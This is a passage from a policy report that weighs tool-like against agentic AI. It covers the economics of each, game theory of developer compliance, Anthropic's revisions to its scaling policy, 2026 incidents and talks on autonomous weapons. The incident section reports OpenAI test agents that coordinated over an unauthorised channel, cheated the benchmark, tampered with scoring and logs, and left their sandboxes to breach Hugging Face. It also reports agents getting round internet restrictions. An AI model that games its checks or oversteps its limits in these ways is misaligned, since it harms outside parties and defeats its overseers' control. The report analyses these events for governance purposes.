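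Tool World also has only narrow, specialised AI, so the comparison combines a limit on capability with a limit on autonomy. It excludes a superintelligent oracle, which could help researchers far more than the 90% the model allows. A country that kept such an oracle and only barred it from planning would lose less than Sytsma's figures imply.

Agent World doesn't require long-term planners. The model treats each agent as a worker and ignores its planning horizon, so a million agents with week-long tasks would add as much output as a million with ten-year plans. The model therefore estimates the cost of keeping people in every job, and most of that cost might disappear under a goal restriction that let agents work on short, limited tasks. People would still have to decide what the agents should do. If that became a bottleneck, some of the growth would be lost, but the model doesn't separate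 this loss from the rest.

Other assumptions favour Agent World. Sytsma treats agents as perfect substitutes for people. If agents needed human partners, the size of the human workforce would still limit growth. He also sets no explicit limit on electricity, although some runs contain thousands of times more agents than people.

The result depends most on χ, the amount of computation one agent needs, for which there is no direct evidence. Sytsma's range for it is 100 to 100,000 petaFLOP-days. A petaFLOP-day is the computation a computer does in a day at a million billion operations a second. But his starting estimate for the human brain implies that a day's work takes about a quarter of a petaFLOP-day. If agents became that efficient, the range would greatly underestimate their number.

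Sytsma also finds that growth barely improves where agents make up less than a quarter of researchers. Where they make up at least 90%, the growth advantage by 2045 is at least 25 percentage points a year. These results don't establish that a compromise would lose nearly all of the gain, because the share of agents in these runs results from cheap hardware and productive agents, not from policy. The runs don't show what would happen if agents were cheap and productive but a law kept their share at half.

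Other people's forecasts differ at least as widely. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%.

### Why agents might beat tools at everything

People argued about tools and agents long before RAND's estimates. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He criticised the institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of AI, for neglecting a safer kind of AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the user can ignore. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the result. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always leave out that last step, and he expected even very capable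 AI to work as a tool by default.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied that most software already acts without asking. A computer reallocates its memory and a car adjusts its fuel mix, because asking a person each time would be more trouble than the answer was worth. He also doubted that people could check a superintelligent tool's plans, or that a program to explain them honestly would be easy to write.

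The independent researcher Gwern took the argument further in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, where "want" is a joking reference to incentives. Gwern argues that agents will beat tools at both acting and thinking.

An AI that can act without waiting for human approval saves time. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, a faster computer can at most double the overall speed. Suppose the cholera system needs four hours to draw up a plan and officials need six to approve it. A system that planned instantly would cut the total from ten hours to six. Any further savings would have to come from the officials' six hours, so a faster planner makes it more tempting to remove them from the process.

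Human oversight may also stop improving results. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose among moves that the program suggested. By around 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won because the people on the opposing team made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square. But chess favours machines because its rules are complete. City officials may know things that the system doesn't, such as which neighbourhood will refuse to drink chlorinated water.

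The less familiar argument, about intelligence, is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to look at next. Suppose sewage leaks into a long water pipe somewhere between 1,000 test points, and all the water beyond the leak is dirty. Someone who had to choose every test point in advance would need nearly all 1,000 tests to be sure of finding the leak. A system that tested the middle, then the middle of the half containing the leak, and so on, would need only about ten. Similarly, AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, and became superhuman only after it had played against itself and learned from the results.

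Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent can never be worse than the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when to do this. It also does not address safety, since an agent that can limit itself to answering questions may not do so.

The argument about intelligence is probably right, but it is weaker against a ban on real-world planning than against tools in Karnofsky's strict sense. Many of Gwern's examples stay inside the computer, such as choosing which part of a sentence to process or which data to train on. AlphaGo's games against itself also changed nothing outside the machine. A law could allow all of this and still forbid plans for the water supply. When learning requires action in the world, a tool can recommend the next test and a person can carry it out, as Karnofsky proposed. Running ten tests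 by hand takes longer than running ten automatically, but much less time than running 1,000 by hand.

The argument about speed is harder to answer because it applies to every decision that somebody wants made quickly. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, makes the commercial version of the argument, which is that companies build agents because their users want them.

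Karnofsky, the main defender of tool AI, considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. Even he thought someone would have to enforce the choice to keep AI a tool, with security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

### Bounded services and collaboration

Eric Drexler, an engineer who worked at the University of Oxford, thinks the choice between a tool and a single all-purpose agent is too narrow. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes general intelligence as a large collection of services, each performing a certain kind of task. Together they could automate almost everything people do, including AI research. In a 2018 talk at the EA Global conference, he said that agents would be useful products of this technology but not central to it.

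His earlier report describes how developers might build such services even after AI has begun to improve itself. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, starts with a capable AI system whose inner workings nobody understands. ("MDL" stands for minimum description length, a measure of how compactly something can be written down.) His method has four steps:

1. Developers use the system to build the smallest program that can still learn anything. Facts about the world take up space and aren't needed for learning, so the program leaves them out, along with any plans that depend on them.
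2. They teach copies of this program only what a certain task requires. A designer of fast aircraft learns about heat and airflow but nothing about politics.
3. Each specialist works with the computing resources its operators assign, delivers an answer and stops. Operators can then restore a saved copy, so that it doesn't accumulate information from one task to the next.
4. Developers connect specialists to solve larger problems.

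Drexler's method could preserve much of the value of superintelligence in engineering and mathematics. It is less suited to managing a city's cholera outbreak. One specialist could calculate chlorine doses and another could route trucks, but a plan for the whole outbreak also depends on local politics, geography and how frightened people behave, which are subjects Drexler would leave out. He also warns that safe components might form a dangerous system when connected. The method seems to lose less value on closed problems than on those that require real-world planning.

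In an essay on human-AI collaboration, the economist Gabriel Unger and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan deny that technology leads inevitably to full automation. They say too much research goes into replacing people, partly because of the culture of computer science. They want AI that shows its intermediate steps, responds quickly enough for a conversation, and lets a person steer continuously. Today's coding agents mostly take an instruction and return a result, and many programmers who supervise them report overload and burnout.

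Such designs would answer part of Gwern's objection. A person who follows the work as it happens doesn't need six hours at the end to approve it. But the person still reads at human speed, so the approach can't help when a decision must be made in milliseconds or when one official would have to follow ten thousand agents.

### What agents deliver so far

There is little evidence from actual use, and it doesn't yet resemble Agent World. Sytsma sets ω at 1 or more, meaning each agent is at least as productive as an average worker, but he accepts that existing systems may fall short of this. OpenAI estimates that its agents complete fewer than half of research tasks of two to eight hours, which supports his caveat. Those agents are useful, but someone has to find and fix their failures.

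Unger and Narayanan report that a small but growing number of businesses have turned to collaboration after disappointing attempts at full automation. But Unger and Narayanan have a programme to promote, and disappointed businesses aren't a random sample. Sytsma also notes that studies of present generative AI suggest it complements human labour more than it replaces workers, as it does in Tool World.

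Wider economic estimates are also inconclusive. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) calls the effect of generative AI on labour productivity uncertain. It distinguishes innovations whose effect on growth fades once everyone has adopted them from general-purpose technologies and new methods of invention. If AI is of the first kind, Tool World's small gain is realistic. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models modest, substantial and extreme scenarios. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030.

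Slow results so far are weak evidence that agents will never deliver much. Sytsma points out in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (2025) that electricity and the internet also took a long time to change the economy. A rule against agents would give up relatively little now, but its cost would grow as agents improved, and people would have to keep the rule even when it cost the most.

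### Two developers who would both prefer to wait

A developer deciding whether to follow a rule compares what it would earn by keeping the rule or breaking it, and those earnings depend on its competitors. A cost to the whole economy doesn't by itself make anyone break the rule.

Suppose developers A and B each decide whether to keep to tools or sell agents. All the numbers are invented. If both keep to tools, each earns 10 a year. If only one sells agents, it earns 18 and the other earns 5. If both sell agents, each earns 12, because customers will pay more for agents. Each developer that sells agents also adds a 2% chance of a catastrophe that would cost both of them 100, which takes 2 from the expected earnings of each. The table gives A's result first:

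| | B keeps to tools | B sells agents |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to tools** | 10, 10 | 3, 16 |
| **A sells agents** | 16, 3 | 8, 8 |

If B keeps to tools, A does better by selling agents (16 instead of 10). If B sells agents, A still does better by selling them (8 instead of 3). B is in the same position, so both sell agents and get 8, although each would get 10 if both kept to tools. This can happen even if neither is reckless or mistaken about the risk.

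The outcome depends on the size of the risk. If each developer's agents added less than 1%, both developers would be better off selling them. If they added more than 8%, neither would want to sell them even without a rule. Between 1% and 7%, both would sell agents but would be better off if neither did. This range widens as agents become more valuable. If a developer that sold agents alone could earn 30 instead of 18, it would sell them at any risk below 20%. Neither developer counts the harm to anyone else, and each acts on its own estimate of the risk. If the real figure is 10% but B's staff estimate 5%, B will sell agents.

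Developers who face this choice every year have more reason to keep to tools. B can announce that it will sell agents as soon as A does. If A sold agents anyway, it would gain 6 in the first year and lose 2 in every later year. Keeping to tools is better for A if it values next year's earnings at 75% or more of this year's. If B needs two years to notice, that figure rises to 87%, so quick detection makes an agreement easier to keep. The threat would not deter A if A's agents sped up its own research so much that B could never catch up.

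A penalty can also change the decision, but it has to exceed the 6 that A gains by selling agents alone. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, it must exceed 12.

### Five developers over twenty years

Even developers that nearly always keep a limit may not keep it for long enough. Suppose five developers could build dangerous agents, and each has a 99% chance of keeping the limit in any given year. The chance that all five keep it for twenty years is

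0.99^(5 × 20) = 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

or about 37%. A single developer would have a chance of 82%. With twenty developers, the chance would be less than 2%, which matters because cheaper hardware would let more companies build such agents.

The calculation assumes that the developers' failures are independent, both of each other and from year to year. This is unlikely among competitors in the same market. If events such as a recession or a war put pressure on all of them, they will tend to break the limit in the same years. In the extreme case, where they always break it together, the chance that all five keep it for twenty years rises to 82%, but any failure involves all five at once. Imitation has a different effect. If four developers follow the first one to sell agents, the chance that nobody ever starts is still 37%, but the first violation leads to four more.

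The constant 99% is probably too high. In most of Sytsma's runs, Agent World takes more than a decade to pull ahead, so developers would be much more tempted to give way in the second decade than in the first. If the yearly chance that a developer gives way starts at 1% and grows by a tenth each year, it reaches about 6% in the twentieth year. The chance that all five developers hold out for all twenty years then falls to about 5%.

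If inspections and penalties cut each developer's yearly chance of a violation from 1% to 0.1%, the chance that all five comply for twenty years rises from 37% to 90%. The result would be the same if the yearly chance stayed at 1% but inspectors found and reversed nine out of ten violations before they did any harm. A violation can be reversed only while people can still switch the agent off and nobody has copied it. If Cohen and colleagues are right about capable long-term planners, inspectors would have to arrive before the agent was running.

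Enforcement can also fail. Suppose a law gives a 90% chance that all five developers comply for twenty years while it is in force, but each year there is a 1% chance that a government repeals it or stops applying it. The chance that the law stays in force and all five developers comply for the full twenty years is then about 74%. A treaty carries the same kind of risk for each state that could leave it.

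## How AI companies kept and loosened their own limits, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to stop training more capable systems whenever its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew the promise 29 months later, apparently without ever having had to stop. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven others that followed. The pledge is therefore a useful test of whether a developer will keep a voluntary limit as doing so gets harder.

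Anthropic's restriction on capabilities was conditional. The company wrote that it wanted to make more capable models safe to use, not to prohibit them, and it did not promise to avoid agents or long-term planning.

### The pledge as Anthropic wrote it

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the safety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the day, and Level 3 would cover models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy themselves without human help. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each level required stronger protection than the one below, and the company promised to stop building more capable models, or hold back their release, if it couldn't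 provide that protection.

Anthropic would test for signs of the next level every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that a developer would have needed to reach the same ability without better methods. The tests were meant to turn positive at one-sixth of the effective compute that would make a model dangerous. If a model became dangerous at 600 units, the tests would turn positive at 100. A model that tested negative at 99 units would next be tested at 396, where it would test positive while still short of 600.

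After a positive result, training could continue only if the safeguards for the next level were ready. Otherwise Anthropic would pause training and find out whether the result was a false alarm. If the model had already reached that level, the company would lock down its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

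Anthropic's rules gave it little room to loosen them because competitors were careless. It could loosen them substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, but only after consulting governments. When it measured how much risk a model added, it would leave other companies' language models out of the comparison. It explained that a rival's dangerous model wouldn't make a dangerous Anthropic model acceptable.

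Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. In its public announcement, Anthropic wrote, a little more softly, that the safety levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause.

### Three earlier revisions

Anthropic loosened parts of the policy three times before it removed the pledge. In October 2024, it doubled the longest interval allowed between full tests to six months, because the shorter interval had led its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. It also dropped the sixfold margin, saying that nobody yet knew how large such a margin should be.

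The same revision changed the rule on autonomy, the policy's closest thing to a limit on agents. Until then, early signs that a model could replicate by itself would have triggered the stricter safeguards. From October 2024, such signs triggered only further evaluation and faster preparation, because Anthropic had come to think that replication at that level didn't justify the stricter safeguards.

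The exception for competitors also became much wider. If another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could now lower its own safeguards. It would then have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before training models of the level below. In May, the same month it first activated its level 3 safeguards, it narrowed that level's security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic explained that the main danger at this level came from many people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeats the safeguards could cause this more easily than a theft.

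Each change had a technical reason, and some of the reasons are good. Anthropic also made additions, including thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. But each loosened part made it less likely that the company would have to stop, and an outsider would have found little to object to in any one of them on its own.

### What version 3.0 changed

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 (2026) does not include this description. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following those recommendations unilaterally.

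| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | Publish the risk and the reasons for going ahead |
| Protection against theft by states | Required at a later level | Recommended to the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | New duties once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | New duties once a model could compress two years of AI progress into one |
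| Safeguards for the future | Requirements | Public goals that aren't "hard commitments" |

Anthropic kept its existing protections and a duty to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic must delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

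In the remaining situation, at least one careless competitor is ahead of Anthropic or close behind it, and Anthropic has no duty to delay. Several companies now release leading models within weeks of one another, so Anthropic may well find itself in this situation. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. As in the two-developer game, a conditional promise works only if each side can see what the other is doing.

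In place of the general pledge, Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If that reasoning depends heavily on the risk from competitors' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public mission, must approve it. An outside reviewer has to examine a report only if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions.

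Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, think the reports are valuable, particularly because they cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions in the four and a half months after version 3.0.

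### Why Anthropic withdrew the pledge

Anthropic's main reason for weakening its safety pledge is that the risk depends on what every developer does. It argues that if it stopped and the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*.

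Anthropic made the promise in 2023 even though this argument was already available. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models reached a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing them didn't establish that the models were dangerous. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such trials end, developers have already built stronger models.

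Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and the safeguards for later levels looked impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a RAND report that concludes that security against the most capable states is not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined the later levels loosely enough to be sure of complying, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

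A further reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold. Once it did, it would immediately have had to pay for very expensive safeguards or stop. The same problem would arise under any rule in which a company measures its own systems and loses money if the result is unfavourable.

Holden Karnofsky, who had argued in 2012 for keeping AI a tool, led the work on version 3.0. He was not at Anthropic when it made the original pledge. He now argues that binding commitments are a mistake when people know too little about the future to choose them well.

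CP24 (2026) noted that Anthropic announced the change in the same week as its dispute with the Pentagon over military use. The two events only coincided in time, and Anthropic's stated reasons were competition and the difficulty of measuring risk.

Anthropic says the burden of the level 3 safeguards was reasonable. It withdrew the pledge because it expected a heavier burden at the higher levels, and it says openly that it wanted to withdraw before reaching them. In the earlier calculation with five developers, the chance of giving way rose as the temptation grew, but Anthropic gave way before the temptation had reached full strength.

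### A broken promise, or a policy that always allowed changes

Few critics wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had once said it would. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it was better to announce the change than to quietly ignore the policy later. But he objects that people had relied on the company's promises, and that breaking them makes later trust and coordination harder, both with Anthropic and between companies and governments.

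Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and the exception for competitors had been in it since 2024. But some employees had described the pledge as firm. When a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that they were "very clear" and that the critic must not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Hubinger has since said he meant that the policy drew clear lines, not that those lines would never change.

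Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wants people to hold the company responsible for the promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had never believed in the policy, asked others to notice how often such promises turn out to be empty.

Mowshowitz also disputes that the old exception allowed what Anthropic is doing now. The old exception applied only if another developer had reached a threshold or was about to, and if the extra risk from Anthropic was small. Version 3.0 lets Anthropic reach the threshold first if it lacks a clear lead. Williams and Freund give the old exception more weight. They argue that it made every commitment conditional in principle, and they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. Even so, they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other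 companies will weaken their rules without adding anything in return. They also point out that a pause could have signalled the danger more credibly than a published report, because the company would have given up revenue to reduce it.

Mowshowitz seems right about the wording, and the staff statements show that the company benefited from an impression it did little to correct. The pledge still had an effect while it lasted. By its own account, Anthropic built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons because the policy required them, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. The pledge gave Anthropic a reason to build safeguards that were practical for it, but nobody found out whether it would have made the company stop, though Habryka had opened a prediction market on whether the company's commitments would ever force it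 to pause, and the market had fallen to about 0% by the time of Mowshowitz's post.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A limit can also fail without anyone at the company deciding to loosen it. Developers test agents in sandboxes, computing environments meant to keep the agents' actions from affecting anything outside. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI got out of theirs.

Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It said it didn't know whose agent it was. It had already reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had pieced together more than 17,000 recorded events from a single weekend, according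 to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a system exploits security flaws. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards, and says that a research model it used only internally was mainly responsible for what followed. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, sent three people to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives their main findings. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel. Within four hours, they had found a way to cheat that worked for the whole test. They then worked together for several days to get the scoring program to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

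Some of the failures were human. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that in May, two months before the break-in, agents had used shared internal software to communicate in unexpected ways. In early July, agents compromised the same software and caused an outage. The company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's staff couldn't have repaired the flaw that finally let the agents out, because nobody had known about it, but they could have stopped the tests after the outage.

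Nobody had told the agents to leave their sandboxes or to attack another company. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking for the answers to the test in Hugging Face's data, and that one of the company's investigators thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR concluded in August that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the scoring program worked. On either account, they left their sandboxes to get a better score.

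This is close to what Cohen and his colleagues predicted with the example of the camera and the box. The agents focused on whatever produced the score, which here was a program that judges answers instead of a camera. The case also illustrates Cohen's warning about tests that give an agent a real opportunity to escape. But it supports only part of his argument, because the agents gave no sign of planning years ahead or trying to secure lasting control. They pursued a test score for some days, and Hugging Face caught and contained them. The same motive would have been much more dangerous in agents that were better at avoiding detection.

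Better sandboxes would presumably have helped, but researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that they will be enough as agents become more capable.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July, soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic revealed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Code from one of the models had run on 15 systems.

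Human error explains more of the result here. Anthropic's staff had configured the tests wrongly, so systems whose task was to attack could reach real organisations, and up to three months passed before the company told the public. A system that attacks a real target believing it is part of the exercise hasn't knowingly crossed a limit, so these cases are weaker evidence about what AI systems will do to get a high score. They do provide strong evidence that the people running a test can easily fail to notice that it has reached real targets. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters.

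### What the companies stopped

After the break-in, OpenAI delayed some of its own training. In August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted its external security tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

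OpenAI began releasing its next model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. It had placed Astra in the highest cyber risk category of its own framework, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. It therefore gave only a small group of testers the full cyber functions, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. This limit restricts users instead of stopping development, and OpenAI has already said it plans to widen access and relax the safeguards for approved organisations.

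A second and broader pause followed within weeks. On 20 September, an agent in training got round restrictions on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved operating tools. The Press Trust of India links the pause to this agent, while the Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), links it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

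OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

| Limit | How long it lasted | What the company gave up | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | 29 months | The cost of new safeguards, but no pause | Anthropic rewrote its policy |
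| OpenAI's August training pause | Two weeks | Two weeks of this training | OpenAI resumed |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest run | Until 28 August | A later start | OpenAI started the run |
| Anthropic's halted tests and training | Several weeks | Delays to testing and training | Anthropic's own decision |
| OpenAI's September pause | From late September | Work with tools on its most capable models | OpenAI is to decide when its safeguards are sufficient |
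| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September | A planned product | OpenAI would have to reverse its decision |

The cancelled release is the best evidence that a company will accept a commercial loss because a system doesn't respect its limits. OpenAI had competitors ready to take its customers and was seeking a very large investment. Under a strict version of the two-developer game, it would have released the model anyway. One explanation is that the game counts only a distant catastrophe, whereas an agent that attacked a customer or a government website would do its developer serious harm soon. These months also fit fairly well with Russell's expectation that one bad failure can frighten a whole industry into caution.

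But most of these pauses followed a visible event, such as a break-in or an agent caught outside its limits. Under its 2023 pledge, Anthropic would have stopped training based on a test result, before any accident. The pauses that have ended also lasted only weeks. Version 3.0 removed a duty that might have required Anthropic to pause for years, with no accident to justify the pause to investors. The record therefore gives little reason to hope that a company would voluntarily refrain from using a superintelligent planner for decades, particularly if the planner worked well and showed no visible sign of danger.

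### Outside checks and the White House Accord

In all these cases, companies judged their own compliance with the limits they had set. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement that would bring in outsiders. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

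Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October, he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. The accord is too recent for its audits to have a track record, but the investigation at OpenAI gives some idea of what an auditor would need.

The investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. OpenAI limited their examination to the period from 7 to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May. An auditor on the same terms could accurately describe what the agents did that week but could not establish whether the company should have stopped them earlier. The Decoder reports that, for a thorough investigation of why agents misbehave, METR wants outsiders to be able to run the models themselves, read complete records and interview staff. They would also search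 the training data to see how often similar behaviour had occurred during training. Ideally, they would also remove parts of that data and train again to find out which parts caused the behaviour.

An auditor with all this access would still usually compare a company's conduct with the company's own rules. Such an auditor would have found little wrong at Anthropic in February 2026, because the policy allowed revisions if the board approved them after consulting the trust, and the company published the new version by the day it took effect. To prevent such a change, someone outside the company would need the power to refuse it, and the accord gives nobody that legal power.

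## Keeping humans in decisions to use force

Governments can make binding rules, which the White House Accord lacks. For more than ten years they have discussed one that would restrict lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. These discussions are the longest-running attempt to keep one kind of real-world decision away from machines.

A remotely piloted drone sends its operator a picture, and the operator chooses what to hit. An autonomous drone might search an area, identify a vehicle as a tank and strike it while its operator does something else. It counts as an agent, but it plans only a few minutes ahead. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, activists say that armed forces have already deployed such drones in some conflict zones, though not yet widely.

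The International Committee of the Red Cross argues for limits on autonomous weapons because they are unpredictable in a way that a bullet isn't, and because people should never hand life-and-death decisions to machines. Better software could answer the first objection, but the second would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

### How one state can block a text

The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. Members add rules for particular weapons in separate protocols, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text. If each of the 128 states had a 99% chance of accepting a text, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.99^128, or about 28%. In reality, objections come mainly from states that build these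 weapons, so they aren't random.

In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an autonomous weapons instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The General Assembly can adopt resolutions over objections, but they aren't binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year. Before the CCW's review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. The Red Cross wanted a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest.

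The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports. Russia also raised procedural objections that forced the chair to cancel several formal meetings. Advocacy groups think Russia, like the United States, wants more freedom to develop AI weapons.

The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to work on a possible accord for two more years, until 2028, but it set no binding limits. A group of government experts will draft an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement",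 while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down".

Nakamitsu has a point, since the experts now have to produce a text, not just discuss the subject. But the CCW will need consensus to adopt that text in 2028, so the states that opposed binding rules can block it.

The majority could also negotiate a treaty elsewhere. Many states did this in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave it because of the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have the same weakness, because the states most able to build them would stay out and their neighbours would then have reason to reconsider their own membership.

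### What Trump and Xi agreed

President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November, two days before the Geneva conference ended. The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a television interview that they had an understanding that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). "SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", according to Frudd (2026).

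VOA reports that none of the written statements released after the talks contains the agreement. On the same trip, however, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, signed up to a written joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

The lack of a text matters because Bessent gave two versions. The first covers "any military decisions". Under the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Suppose a general orders an attack by a thousand drones, which then choose their own targets for three days. The second version allows this because a human launched the operation. The first seems to forbid it, unless the general's order counts as involvement in every later strike.

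Neither leader has much to gain from letting a machine start a war, so both may well keep the narrow version, but the broad version would slow their forces in every battle. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", but in the same interview he said the United States must stay ahead in AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research organisation in Washington, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide and act faster than its adversaries.

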